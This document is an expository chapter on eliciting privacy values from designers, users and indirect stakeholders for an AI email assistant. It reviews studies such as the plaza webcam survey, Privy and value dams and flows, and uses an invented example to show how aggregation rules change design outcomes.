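Computing researchers have created a "plethora" of tools and methods for bringing values into design, according to *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025). A team should decide what results it wants before choosing among them. For example, interviews about imaginary products yield reasons and objections, but they don't require anyone to change a real product.

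Shilton looked for ordinary work practices that do lead to such changes. These practices, which she calls values levers, start conversations about values and build agreement that those values matter to the design. At the phone-sensing laboratory, one lever was testing prototypes on colleagues. Developers had to hand over their own locations and answer questions about their eating, sleep and exercise, and they began to imagine what someone could infer from the answers. This helped the group agree on privacy as a design principle. Staff on the networking project had a similar experience after installing webcams in their office. The new network copied data indiscriminately across servers, and staff ended up pointing the cameras at the ceiling or out of the window.

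The values that come up depend heavily on the example. When the networking engineers discussed email or reading the *New York Times*, they worried about whether people could trust the content. When they discussed cars exchanging data over a limited connection, they talked about efficiency and whose data should go first. A team that tests the assistant only on scheduling meetings will probably hear a lot about speed. The team would learn more by letting the assistant use the developers' own mailboxes to answer real colleagues for two weeks, although a young, healthy team may have few medical diagnoses in its mail.

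Researchers can also record what designers say during a task and trace how it affects the result. In *Analyzing Value Discovery in Design Decisions Through Ethicography*, Chivukula, Gray and Brier (2019) gave eight groups of three design students 45 minutes to redesign a website. Four groups had to increase donations to a hurricane charity "by any means necessary", while the other four had to manipulate customers of an online pharmacy into buying its own brand. The researchers then labelled each remark with the value it seemed to express and linked the remarks to later design decisions.

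Only one of the four charity groups raised privacy or security, when a participant noted that some people don't want an organisation to keep their card details. The other three relied on standard donation forms. Chivukula and colleagues suggest that these groups may have assumed a familiar form would be safe. Privacy wasn't among the values the pharmacy groups discussed most either, although they were designing a shop for medicines.

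These students had design training and some work experience, as most of Wong's participants did, but their task rewarded sales and donations. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but together they suggest that designers can say a lot about privacy when shown a creepy product and may hardly mention it when they have a form to finish. A team that relies only on interviews could therefore overestimate how much its designers' concern for privacy will affect their daily work.

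The recordings also show that naming a value does little to determine how designers act on it. Several charity groups wanted to give donors more information. One considered inflating the average donation so that people would give more, and another moved a progress bar to the bottom of the page so that donors wouldn't stop giving once the charity reached its target. Chivukula and colleagues coded these decisions under the "right to information". An assistant's designer could similarly defend almost any disclosure to a manager as openness.

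Prompts from moral philosophy are another way to draw out designers' values. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), Bednar and Spiekermann question whether the lists of principles that companies give their engineers can cover a technology's wide-ranging ethical effects. Drawing values from the particular technology avoids the problems of a fixed list, but critics say the results lack an ethical foundation. Bednar and Spiekermann therefore study prompts based on utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences; virtue ethics, which is concerned with character; and duty-based ethics.

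Questions about consequences, character and duties might draw out concerns that the assistant's designers would not reach by reading the word "privacy" on a list. A question about consequences might lead them to name the harms already in the stakeholder table. A question about character might raise something new, such as whether users who let software decline every awkward invitation will become worse at being honest with their friends. A question about duties might lead someone to argue that a letter to one's children deserves confidence even if sharing it would cause no harm.

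The theories can widen a discussion without settling it, since two engineers can both accept a duty of confidence and disagree about whether asking for a day off breaches it. However, the criticism about foundations applies to interviews and surveys more generally. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, whom Shilton and Anderson cite, object that designers who discover what stakeholders value tend to treat it as what they ought to value. They note that the public ignored sustainability for a long time until environmental ethicists raised it.

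### Privy and the quality of a risk assessment

Designers' ability to foresee privacy harms is easier to test than their values. In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a tool that helps people without privacy training write a privacy impact assessment, a structured report on how a product might harm privacy and what could be done about it. They first tried a prototype with 11 AI and privacy practitioners from eight companies. Participants wanted the tool to connect each risk to a specific product feature, help them prioritise, and suggest next steps.

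In the resulting tool, Privy, a user describes a product and then lists its intended and unintended uses and who might exploit it. The user summarises what the AI can do and what data it needs, picks out the most important of 12 types of privacy risk, and proposes remedies. Lee and colleagues built one version as a worksheet and another that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model to suggest uses and risks for the product. The model offers only questions about remedies, because the researchers wanted users to find their own answers.

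They then tested Privy with 24 other practitioners who had worked on consumer AI products but weren't privacy experts. They randomly assigned half to each version. Each person assessed either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that chooses the audience for a post, and had to identify three risks and plan how to reduce them. Thirteen privacy experts rated the reports without knowing which version had produced them. On their six-point scale, 3 meant "slightly disagree", 4 "slightly agree" and 5 "agree".

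| Statement the experts rated | Worksheet | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| The plan is a good starting point for the team | 3.42 | 4.69 |
| The plan is tailored to the product | 3.46 | 4.96 |
| The plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

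The language model improved results on every measure, and all the differences were statistically significant. People using the worksheet identified reasonable risks, but the experts rated their plans slightly unfavorably. The practitioners were more confident in their plans, judging them effective for 56 of the 72 risks across both versions. They also found the two versions about equally useful and easy to use, so those who wrote the weaker reports apparently didn't notice that their tool had helped them less.

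It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the practitioners. Some accepted the model's suggestions unchanged, so the experts were partly rating GPT-4.1's writing. Several participants worried about uncritical acceptance. One made a point of thinking of ideas before looking at the suggestions, and another warned that less experienced colleagues might accept whatever appeared. Nobody worked without Privy, so the test also can't show how much the worksheet helps compared with starting from a blank page. GPT-4.1 is well behind today's best models. A newer model would probably write better suggestions, which would make uncritical acceptance a more serious concern.

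These results are encouraging for a team that wants to foresee harms. One participant, using only the worksheet, noticed that the social media feature could expose the user's contacts as well as the user. Teams often miss indirect stakeholders like these. But the scores measure whether privacy professionals consider a risk assessment good. Lee and colleagues didn't ask the people who attend the meetings, or the relatives whom a post might exclude, whether the experts had the right priorities. An expert might rate "the assistant reveals the father's disease to his brother" as a severe risk in a family where keeping the disease from him would cause more hurt.

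### What developers think privacy is, and what their employers reward

As noted earlier, some developers of assisted-living systems used "privacy" to mean data security. One practitioner in Privy's early trial said they were aware of privacy risks only where legal compliance was involved. Under either view, the draft that names Huntington's disease might look fine, since the user has authorised access to the mailbox and the encrypted message goes to the right manager. An interviewer should therefore ask what could go wrong even if nobody breaks in and the company follows the law.

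Developers may also see a problem and have little reason to mention it. In Lee and colleagues' interviews, one participant expected a boss to respond to a privacy assessment with "this is not our first priority". Another said that if the specialist privacy teams raise no issue, "then we're not responsible for it". A third doubted that developers' reports would reach company leadership, because "I wouldn't want to get in trouble saying, hey, I missed this".

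These remarks come from a few people the researchers recruited through their own networks, and the boss's answer was a prediction. But the remarks fit with what the researchers say about the industry, where engineers often carry out privacy decisions made by legal or compliance staff. They also fit with the pharmacy task, in which one student clearly had the relevant value but it didn't change the design. The student said "I feel so dirty" about using limited-time sales to push customers towards particular products, and the group consoled itself that it was well paid.

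Designers will probably report fewer worries when a manager is listening. The team building the assistant could have someone outside the reporting line run the interviews and remove names from the notes. Interviewing designers early would also help, before raising a problem means admitting a mistake. One practitioner in the early trial recalled that his team hadn't thought about privacy until the end, and then had to spend another two weeks working with other engineers.

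Leaders can change these incentives. At the phone-sensing laboratory, senior researchers used persuasion, authority and their control over funding to influence how projects handled ethics, and nobody could use the laboratory's equipment without passing an ethics check. The laboratory was academic and had no quarterly sales targets. In a company, an equivalent rule might be that someone must write down whom a new source of data could expose before anyone gives the assistant access to it.

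### What the team can use from its designers

The most usable results describe a harm that designers foresee and explain why it would happen and why it matters. For example, a designer might say, "The draft may mention the clinic because the assistant treats calendar entries as explanations, and people shouldn't have to justify an absence." This gives engineers a mechanism to look for and other people a reason they can dispute. The first clause alone wouldn't be enough to write a test from. The reason also applies to absences that don't involve illness, such as a job interview on a Thursday morning.

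Designers may also say that a product shouldn't exist. Some of Wong and colleagues' participants struggled when asked how they would improve a product they disliked, because suggesting a change would concede that it could exist. One of them started listing regulations for a hidden camera, then said he didn't think any good would come of it even with those regulations. A questionnaire that asks only for improvements would have recorded the regulations but not his objection. The team should include "don't build this" among the possible answers, and might find that several engineers would refuse to work on the manager edition however accurate it was.

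Designers can't determine how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. Suppose the assistant can avoid nearly all leaks, but only by writing replies so vague that one in ten annoys the recipient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a leak is for the father and how bad a vague reply is for the user, and the designers are neither of these people. Practitioners in the Privy study recognised the difficulty. One said that the hardest part was accommodating people's different willingness to provide data. Another, considering what risk to accept, asked what the company's executives would be comfortable with, but that is a question about who has authority, and answering it wouldn't help the team judge how bad a leak is for the father.

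If the engineers decide that one leak is as bad as five omissions, they should record that ratio as their own guess. Once it is in a training script, it will look like any other setting, and the assistant will apply it to families nobody on the team has met.

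## Asking users and the people described in the data

The team can ask other people how bad a leak is for them instead of guessing. It has to ask more than just the assistant's users, because the father and the sister may never use the assistant, even though their news is in the mailbox. It also has to word its questions so that they don't suggest the answers.

### A camera over a public plaza

A study that questioned both kinds of stakeholder began as research on office windows. Friedman, the psychologist Peter Kahn and their colleagues wanted to know whether a live view on a screen would benefit people in windowless offices as much as a real window. They mounted a high-definition camera facing a plaza with a fountain on a University of Washington building, and displayed the picture on a 50-inch screen in an office below. They planned to measure office workers' recovery from stress, mood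 and creativity.

Everyone in that plan was a user. The researchers then asked who else the installation would affect and thought of the people crossing the plaza, who didn't know that a stranger could watch them on a screen. The method's standard question about indirect stakeholders was enough to identify this group, but the researchers needed a survey to find out what the passers-by thought.

Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) surveyed 750 people in the plaza for *The Watcher and the Watched*. The researchers explained on the form that the plaza was being shown live in someone's office and that faces were recognisable. They first asked how people felt, offering words from "delighted" to "violated", before asking about privacy. People also marked each of seven places where the picture might appear as "all right" or "not all right". The table gives the percentages who objected.

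| Objection | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office display violates my privacy | 17 | 27 | 22 |
| The office display is troubling | 17 | 31 | 23 |
| Not all right in an office with a window, same building | 19 | 28 | 24 |
| Not all right in an office without a window, same building | 21 | 35 | 28 |
| Not all right in one apartment half a mile away | 37 | 59 | 47 |
| Not all right in one apartment in Tokyo | 35 | 57 | 46 |
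| Not all right in thousands of local homes | 32 | 52 | 42 |
| Not all right in thousands of homes in Tokyo | 34 | 55 | 44 |
| Not all right in millions of homes worldwide | 33 | 54 | 43 |

Only 22% called the office display a violation of privacy, but 55% objected to at least one of the seven places. About 45% accepted all seven, and 16% rejected them all. The rest accepted some places and rejected others. Objections roughly doubled when the picture went to a nearby apartment instead of an office in the building. The camera and the plaza were the same, so only the recipient, in contextual integrity terms, had changed.

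The number of viewers had a less predictable effect, and a team that assumed more recipients are always worse would have been wrong. Among people whose answers varied, 80% rejected viewing from a single nearby apartment, but only 66% rejected viewing from thousands of local homes. Later interviews suggested that this was because a larger audience includes more people who could help in an emergency. One interviewee found a viewer in Tokyo less creepy than one up the street, because the viewer in Tokyo couldn't come to the plaza.

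### The same questions for watchers and watched

The researchers also interviewed 120 people, half of them women, for about 20 minutes each. Thirty were passers-by. The other 90 sat in the office: 30 watched the live screen, 30 had the real window and imagined a screen, and 30 faced a closed curtain and imagined one. All the groups answered the same core questions, except that the interviewers asked passers-by about "your privacy" and people in the office about "people's privacy". These are the percentages who answered "not all right":

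| Where the picture appears | Men watching the screen | Men in the plaza | Women watching the screen | Women in the plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a window | 0 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| Office without a window | 0 | 13 | 27 | 29 |
| One nearby apartment | 0 | 21 | 53 | 47 |
| One apartment in Tokyo | 0 | 27 | 53 | 50 |
| Thousands of local homes | 7 | 27 | 47 | 50 |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 7 | 27 | 40 | 57 |
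| Millions of homes worldwide | 0 | 40 | 47 | 50 |
| Someone also records it | 53 | 60 | 79 | 93 |

Men objected much less when they were watching than when they were on screen, while women objected about equally in both roles. Each column represents only 15 people, so 7% is one man, but the difference between the two groups of men was statistically significant across the seven places. According to the University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006), the women's consistency surprised the researchers. They suggest that women feel more vulnerable, for example to stalking, and bring that concern to more of their roles.

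Men who only imagined the screen objected about as often as men in the plaza. Between 40% and 47% of them rejected the nearby apartment, while none of the 15 men in front of the real screen did. A team that asks people to imagine using the assistant might therefore overestimate how much they will worry about their relatives once it saves them an hour a day. Asking the same users before and after a few weeks of use would be better.

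The researchers sorted the interviewees' reasons into ten categories. They developed the categories from half the transcripts, and a second person recoded a fifth of the interviews to check them. Agreement on reasons was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, people who objected appealed to informed consent 38% of the time and to privacy 29% of the time. They also talked about their safety and comfort, and about what people expect in an office or a home. Many people on both sides argued from what the screen resembled, a disagreement that counting votes would not have shown. Some accepted it because it was "just like another window", while others objected that it let people see what they otherwise couldn't.

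### Interviewing someone in the sister's position

In their 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues recommend semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has set questions but can follow up on unexpected answers. The simplest follow-up is to ask "Why?" more than once. In their example, an older person is evaluating a video system that lets relatives check on them. The person doesn't mind the family knowing that there are visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why, the person explains that there might be a new friend, and "It's not their business." An interviewer who stopped at the first complaint would have recorded opposition to the system and missed that the person accepted part of it.

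Interviewers can also ask people directly what privacy means. This lets people define the problem in their own words, but they have many ideas they can't describe on request. Friedman and colleagues usually prefer to ask about something concrete, such as an everyday event, an invented situation or a task the person has just done. The team needs a working definition of privacy first, so that the interviewer knows what to ask about. If the team has adopted contextual integrity, the interviewer can change the recipient, the information or the terms of sharing and see whether the answer changes.

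Suppose an AI assistant drafts a message for a man to send his manager, asking for Friday off because "my sister is getting divorced and I'm helping her move out". To hear from someone in the sister's position, the team interviews a recently divorced woman. The interviewer shows her the message and, without mentioning privacy, asks whether it is all right to send. She says no. When he asks why, she says it is the sister's news. He then asks why it would matter if a manager the sister has never met heard it. She says that her own brother's manager has a son in her daughter's class, and that she was late in telling her daughter about the divorce.

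The interviewer then changes one thing at a time. If the manager lived in another city, the interviewee would mind less. If the message said only "I'm helping my sister move house", she wouldn't mind at all. She thinks that if the brother had to ask his sister's permission first, the sister would soon get tired of being asked.

Her first answer alone suggests that the assistant should get the sister's consent. The later answers suggest instead that the assistant should leave out the divorce, so that nobody has to ask her anything. They also show that a child might hear the news before her mother has told her, a harm the team could easily have missed. One interview can't show how many people would agree, but it gives the team realistic details to use in a survey.

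### Varying one part of an information flow

As Flemings and Annavaram (2026) note in *PrivacySim*, studies of what people share with chatbots usually present short vignettes based on contextual integrity. The researcher lists options for each part of the flow, combines them and asks whether each resulting flow is acceptable. A modest grid for the assistant might use these:

| Part of the flow | Options |
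|---|---|
| Sender: an assistant working for your... | child, sibling, spouse, friend, colleague |
| Recipient | that person's manager, a co-worker, another relative, a doctor, an insurer |
| Information about you | diagnosis, clinic appointment, divorce, pregnancy, debt, home address |
| Terms | you agreed; the recipient needs it for a decision; the recipient promised confidentiality; no terms stated |

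This gives 5 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 600 vignettes. One would be, "Your sister's assistant tells her manager that you have a clinic appointment. The manager has promised to keep this confidential." If only the recipient changes, from the manager to an insurer, any difference in the answers beyond chance should be due to that change. The respondent is the subject of all 600 vignettes. Adding the respondent's young child and elderly parent as subjects would triple the total to 1,800.

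Few people would judge all 600 vignettes, so the team has to divide them among participants. If each person judges 30 and the team wants 50 judgements of each vignette, it needs 30,000 judgements from 1,000 people. Even then, the result for a vignette that divides people evenly would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The team can estimate the overall effect of a recipient much more precisely, because each recipient appears in 120 vignettes.

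A smaller design starts from one ordinary flow and changes one part at a time, which takes only 17 vignettes. But it can't show how the parts interact. A person's agreement might matter a great deal when the recipient is an insurer and hardly at all when it is a doctor. The team could use interviews to decide which combinations to include. The interviews would also partly answer Le Dantec and colleagues' objection to starting from the researchers' own list, since a survey can't measure a recipient or a worry that nobody put in the grid.

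### Two recent surveys of AI users

Researchers can also survey people about values in general. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) studied system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, which take precedence over the user's requests. They asked 109 people to rate the importance of thirteen values from value-sensitive design, including privacy, trust, courtesy and environmental sustainability. Almost 80% rated privacy extremely important, and it had the highest average rating. But even the lowest-rated value averaged 3.3 out of 5, so the ratings show little about what people would give up.

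Participants in the survey also chose up to five of the thirteen values for each of three topics that system prompts cover, such as safety or communication style. Freedom from bias now came first on average, followed by trust and then privacy. The choices depended on the topic. For example, more than 70% chose privacy for instructions about legal compliance and safety, while courtesy and calmness were popular mainly for communication style. The assistant's messages involve several of these topics at once, so the team couldn't apply one ranking from this survey to every draft.

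Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about particular disclosures instead. They analysed answers from 203 people in the United States, who imagined training a personal assistant on a website built for the study. For each piece of data a task might need, participants chose whether to always share it, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it. They chose "always" for 55.6% of requests in entertainment and 22.2% in finance.

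Health and fitness came second, at 48.9%, well above work at 30.8%. The health requests came from tools such as a hospital booking service and a fitness tracker, which plausibly need health data. A colleague who wants to arrange a meeting doesn't need it, so the figure isn't evidence that about half of such disclosures are fine for the email assistant. Answers also varied within a domain. In travel, people chose "always" for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans.

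Participants disagreed most about sensitive items. They split almost evenly over account credentials and employment details, while nearly everyone gave the same answer about music listening history. Individually, about 85% either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, but only 32% to 44% did so in shopping, finance and travel. A single setting for "how private I am" would therefore suit some people and subjects much better than others.

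Wu and colleagues also included data that the tasks didn't need, and participants who wrongly believed an item was necessary shared it about 78% of the time. So a user's permission is weak evidence that a disclosure is appropriate, especially if the assistant has just implied that it needs the information. Participants were more protective of some information about other people. They withheld a child's name 65% of the time, even when the task called for it.

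Unlike the plaza study, this one found no substantial difference between men and women. The results may differ because the plaza survey asked about strangers watching a person's body in a known place, or because the studies are about twenty years apart. The assistant's team should check for a difference in its own data instead of assuming one.

### Attitudes, wording and recruitment

People often share information that they say they want to protect. Researchers call this gap between attitudes and behaviour the privacy paradox. Someone who worries about telling a chatbot about an illness may still do so to get a useful answer. That person may have weighed the benefit against the risk, be tired of privacy decisions, or see no other way to get help. A team can't tell which from the behaviour alone, so it can't infer from heavy use of the assistant that users are content with what it discloses.

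Records of behaviour are even less informative about indirect stakeholders, because they show only what users do with their relatives' news. To learn the sister's preferences, the team has to rely on what people in her position say about realistic cases.

Those answers depend partly on the wording. In the plaza survey, 28% of people who read that the video was being recorded called it a privacy violation, compared with 22% of those who read that it wasn't and 20% of those whose form didn't say. The order of questions may matter too. The plaza researchers avoided the word "privacy" at first, but they accept that their questions may still have prompted some concerns, which would make their figures an upper bound. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, asked about privacy concerns at the start and warned that the assistant might request unnecessary data, because they wanted participants to be as careful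 as they would be when training a real one.

A survey can defensibly ask the privacy questions first or later, but the results aren't directly comparable. A team could randomly assign half its respondents to see the privacy questions first and report how much the order changed the answers. If 60% of respondents say yes to "may the assistant mention the clinic?" in one version and 40% do in the other, the team shouldn't treat either figure as the public's view.

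Recruitment limits how far the results generalize. People aged 18 to 25 made up 56% of respondents in the plaza survey and 90% of those interviewed. Wu and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 44% of Neumann and colleagues' participants used AI at least daily. None of these samples is a good guide to the views of, for example, a 70-year-old with Huntington's disease on the software his children use.

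Recruiting indirect stakeholders through users raises its own privacy problem, because a user who names ill relatives discloses the kind of information the study is about. The team could recruit through patients' organisations instead. It could also recruit from the general public, since nearly everyone both receives family news and appears in it. Following the plaza study, it could randomly assign half its respondents to judge a message about their sister's illness, and the other half to judge a message from their sister about the respondent's own illness. If 30% of one half and 45% of the other would object, the team would need about 160 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the plaza interviews had.

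### Language models as participants

Recruiting real participants is slow and expensive, so a team may want a language model to answer as though it were the father or the sister. Flemings and Annavaram tested how well this works for privacy decisions. They used 1,000 participants from five published studies, including Wu and colleagues', and told nine language models about each person's experience with AI, stated attitudes to privacy and, where available, age, education and similar details. The models then predicted the person's answers to seven to ten questions about sharing data.

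The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, while random guessing on a five-point scale would be right 20% of the time. Most of the improvement over chance came from general knowledge about what people find acceptable. The models averaged about 35% with no information about the person, and adding the person's experience and attitudes raised this to only 38.6%. The scoring was strict, since on most of the scales an answer one step away counted as wrong.

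Stated attitudes were often a worse guide than experience with AI, and Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox. But much of the behaviour in their data is self-reported. One of the five studies asked people how often they share identifying details with a chatbot, and Wu and colleagues' participants responded to invented tasks. The result is therefore better evidence of a gap between general attitudes and specific answers than of a gap between what people say and what they do.

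Models released since then may do better, but in this test larger models were only slightly more accurate than smaller ones from the same family, and more reasoning changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by less than one percentage point. The descriptions may have contained too little about each person. For example, knowing that someone is 45 and worried about online companies doesn't reveal whether they have told their daughter about a divorce.

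A survey team mostly needs to know how opinions are distributed rather than to predict each individual's, so the models' tendency to assume an average person is a problem. Without personal information, four of the leading models matched people with middling concern and experience about 40% of the time, but people with strong privacy concerns only 34% of the time. Simulated passers-by might therefore have underrepresented the 16% of people in the plaza survey who objected to every display.

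Simulated participants could still help the team find confusing vignettes before it pays people to read them, but the judgements should come from people. If the team trained the assistant on another language model's guesses about the sister, the team could not tell whether anyone in her position agreed with those guesses.

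## Deciding between conflicting privacy values

The assistant's team will get conflicting answers from its interviews and surveys. In value-sensitive design, a value tension exists when supporting one value makes it harder to support another. Friedman and colleagues point out that tensions can also arise within one person. The user may want the manager's sympathy but also want to keep the family's troubles out of the office. Tensions can also shift over time. The father may care less about secrecy in two years, when his symptoms are obvious to everyone.

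### Treating a conflict as a constraint

The team can treat most conflicts as constraints on the design by writing down what any acceptable draft must do, rather than asking whether privacy or openness matters more. That question assumes the team has already thought of every possible draft. For example, the request for a day off to see the neurologist must let the manager plan cover without revealing the sister's genetic risk, and the manager may need only the date.

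Some constraints are easier to meet by changing something other than the software. Friedman and colleagues count laws, company policies and working practices among the things a team can design. In one project with an industry partner, they wrote a privacy addendum to the open-source licence for a location-aware phone system. A company that buys the assistant could decide that employees needn't give a reason for a single day's leave, which would remove most of the pressure to mention the father.

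A story that Alexei Czeskis and colleagues wrote for a study of phone-monitoring apps shows a harder conflict. A father called Paul secretly installs an app that lets him read his teenage son's messages and listen through the phone's microphone. He feels reassured, but he also learns a great deal about his son's best friend, Jon, and wonders whether to tell Jon's parents. When the son finds out, he throws the phone away. Designers have many options between secret monitoring and no monitoring, such as collecting less information or telling the teenager about the app. Participants in the study considered the app first as a parent using it and then as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parent used it. If a parent accepts the app in one role but rejects it in the other, designers need to know, because the objection is a constraint on the design.

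Sometimes every design that supports one value damages another. In these cases, Friedman and colleagues recommend "a good deal of discussion among the stakeholders" to find workable solutions. Such discussion is feasible for a workplace tool with a few hundred users. But the assistant will write millions of messages about people who will never meet its developers, so the team will eventually need a rule for choosing between the values.

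### UrbanSim's short list of project values

The team that built UrbanSim, led by Alan Borning and others, faced conflicts that discussion was unlikely to resolve. Residents and officials wanted affordable housing, room for businesses to expand, short commutes, open space, property rights and minimal government intervention. The team decided not to rank these. It committed the simulation to three values of its own and left the rest to the stakeholders.

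The three project values were fairness, accountability and democracy. Fairness meant that the simulation should not discriminate against any group or favour one mode of transport or policy. Accountability meant that people should be able to check whether the simulation reflected their values and judge how far to trust its forecasts. Democracy meant that the simulation should support public planning decisions, so the team concluded that it shouldn't favour or rule out any set of stakeholder values in advance.

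The software represented stakeholders' own values through indicators, which are variables that each summarise one aspect of a simulated future. Examples include the acres of rural land that towns absorb each year, the degree to which poor households live apart from others, and the shares of journeys by car and by public transport. A web page grouped the indicators under economic, environmental and social headings. Two residents who disagreed about a new freeway could each choose the indicators they cared about and compare the same forecasts. The software stored its results in a database that made it easy to add indicators later for values that nobody had mentioned at the start.

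To support accountability, the team published its source code, bug reports and test results. It also ran the model on 1980 data from Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, and compared its forecast for 1994 with what happened. The forecast and actual employment patterns had a correlation of 0.917. This is some evidence that the model was accurate, at least about jobs in that region, and sceptics could look at the comparison themselves.

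The separation limits the designers' power but doesn't remove it. Somebody chose the three project values, and a resident who would rather leave planning to experts might reject democracy as one of them. Somebody also chose the first indicators, and a value with no indicator is easy to overlook when people compare plans.

The assistant's team could copy part of UrbanSim's approach. The team might commit to not favouring users over the people they write about just because users pay, and to letting anyone inspect the assistant's rules for disclosing health information. It could leave open how freely a family talks about illness. But UrbanSim only had to display the consequences of each plan, and elected officials then decided, whereas the assistant has to write a message that either mentions Huntington's disease or doesn't.

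### Value dams and flows

The method of value dams and flows reaches a decision in two steps. The team first removes every design option that more than a set share of stakeholders strongly oppose (the dams), then favours the remaining options that many stakeholders find appealing (the flows). Because the dams come first, strong opposition from a few people can eliminate an option that most people like.

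Jessica Miller, Friedman and Gavin Jancke introduced the method in *Value Tensions in Design* (2007), a study at a large software company. They were designing CodeCOOP, the knowledge-sharing tool that Janet Davis compared with BlueReach. Employees' reputation, privacy and awareness of one another's work were in tension. For example, posting anonymously protects employees who ask questions but prevents those who answer from getting credit.

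According to *Integrating Technical with Other Investigations*, a University of Washington course handout, the researchers used dams and flows to turn data about users' views into decisions about technical features and company policy. The features they considered included anonymous posts and feedback on how often people used the system. The policies covered whether and how managers would reward contributors in annual performance reviews. Friedman and colleagues report that the features and policies together achieved a successful balance, and the handout presents the project as proof that value-sensitive design can work in industry. Friedman took part in the project and taught the course, so neither verdict is independent, although the researchers evaluated the system after it was deployed.

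The threshold for a dam has no theoretical basis so far. Friedman and colleagues say that researchers have used roughly 7 to 10% and that finding a suitable threshold is an open research question. The exact figure can matter a great deal in small studies. In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010) interviewed 13 people with implanted heart devices about eight mock-ups of security systems, including a tattoo of the device's password that medical staff could read in an emergency. With 13 patients, a single strong objection is 7.7% of the sample, which exceeds a 7% threshold but not a 10% one.

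Some of the systems were technically sound but unacceptable to patients, for reasons including self-image and unwelcome historical associations. Denning and colleagues therefore extended the method to suggest several complementary systems, so that a patient who disliked one could use another. They warn that offering several options complicates usability, regulation and costs. The assistant could similarly offer users several settings, but the father and his child may want different things from the same message.

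*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) suggests dams for chatbots, set as thresholds on some features. For the email assistant, a dam could forbid any type of disclosure to which more than 10% of the people described strongly object. The team would have to measure how strongly people object, which a yes-or-no question can't do. At least 24% of people in the plaza survey objected to each of the seven displays, so a 10% dam that counted every objection as strong would have eliminated all seven.

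A dam also protects a minority only if it is larger than the dam's threshold. People from families with Huntington's disease would be a tiny fraction of any general sample, so all of them could object without reaching 7%. The team could count objections separately within each group, but then it would have to decide which groups to count.

### Three drafts and a hundred people

An invented example shows how much these decisions matter. Suppose the assistant can explain an absence in three ways. Draft A is vague ("I can't come in on Friday"), draft B is partial ("I have a family medical appointment") and draft C is full ("I'm taking my father to a neurologist because he has Huntington's disease"). The team asks 100 people to score each draft from 0 to 10, and everyone within a group gives the same scores.

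| Group | People | A: vague | B: partial | C: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Recipients | 30 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| People described | 20 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

The team could combine the scores in any of these ways, counting a score of 2 or less as a strong objection:

| Rule | Calculation | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 100 people | A 3.9, B 6.1, C 6.7 | C |
| Majority vote | 80 people prefer C, 20 prefer A | C |
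| Average of the three groups' averages | A 4.7, B 6.0, C 5.7 | B |
| Dam at 15% | 30% strongly object to A and 20% to C, leaving B | B |
| Dam at 25% | Only A goes, and 80 people prefer C to B | C |
| The person described decides | That group gives A its highest score | A |

Each draft wins under at least one rule, even though everyone's preferences stay the same. Each rule also has some justification. Averaging over people gives everyone equal weight. Averaging over groups stops the people described from losing simply because the team recruited fewer of them. Giving the decision to the person described follows from defining privacy as control over one's own information.

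The sample can change the result even if the team keeps the same rule. Suppose the team averages scores across people and recruits more of the people described, who give the same scores as the first 20. B overtakes C once there are 33 of them, and A wins once there are 76. A recruiter who is just trying to fill a quota could therefore determine whether managers hear about the diagnosis.

How the team defines the groups matters as much. Value-sensitive design distinguishes direct from indirect stakeholders. Users and recipients are both direct, so a team might reasonably combine them into one group and average its score with the indirect group's. A then scores 5.8, B 5.7 and C 4.2, so the vague draft wins.

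A team can interview everyone carefully, report their answers honestly, and still end up with the draft its lead designer wanted, because the result can depend on how the team combines the answers. The designer may not even be aware of favouring one side. Someone who finds vague messages irritating will probably think averaging over people is the obvious method and see no reason to try another. Choosing whom to consult carries a similar risk. According to *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026), unexamined intuitions about whom to include have caused severe harm, often to people who were already marginalised.

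Formal weighting doesn't solve this problem. Some researchers recommend the best-worst method, in which experts choose the most and least important values and compare the others with those two to calculate weights. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) describes the method as promising for conflicting values but notes that it relies on expert opinion and may misrepresent what individual users want. For the assistant, the method would replace one designer's view of the father's privacy with a panel's, which might well be an improvement but would still not include the father in the decision.

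The team can at least choose its groups, rule and threshold before it sees any scores, and then publish the results under the main alternatives. In the example, draft B does fairly well because no group scores it below 5. A team that chose B could give that reason and also admit that most of the people it asked preferred C.

### Whether the method needs an ethical theory

Some philosophers think that value-sensitive design can't make these choices properly because it has no ethical theory. Manders-Huits, like van Wynsberghe and Robbins, objects that finding out what stakeholders value doesn't show what they ought to value. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports her conclusion that the method can't distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims".

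The zeros in the example illustrate her point. One father may have given draft C a zero because he fears an insurer will hear about his children's risk, while another may simply dislike being talked about at his son's office. These reasons seem to deserve different weights, but every rule that uses only the scores treats them alike.

Manders-Huits wants designers to combine value-sensitive design with an explicit ethical framework. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren agree in *Why Value Sensitive Design Needs Ethical Commitments*, and they favour a mid-level theory, which uses principles such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy without requiring a complete account of right and wrong.

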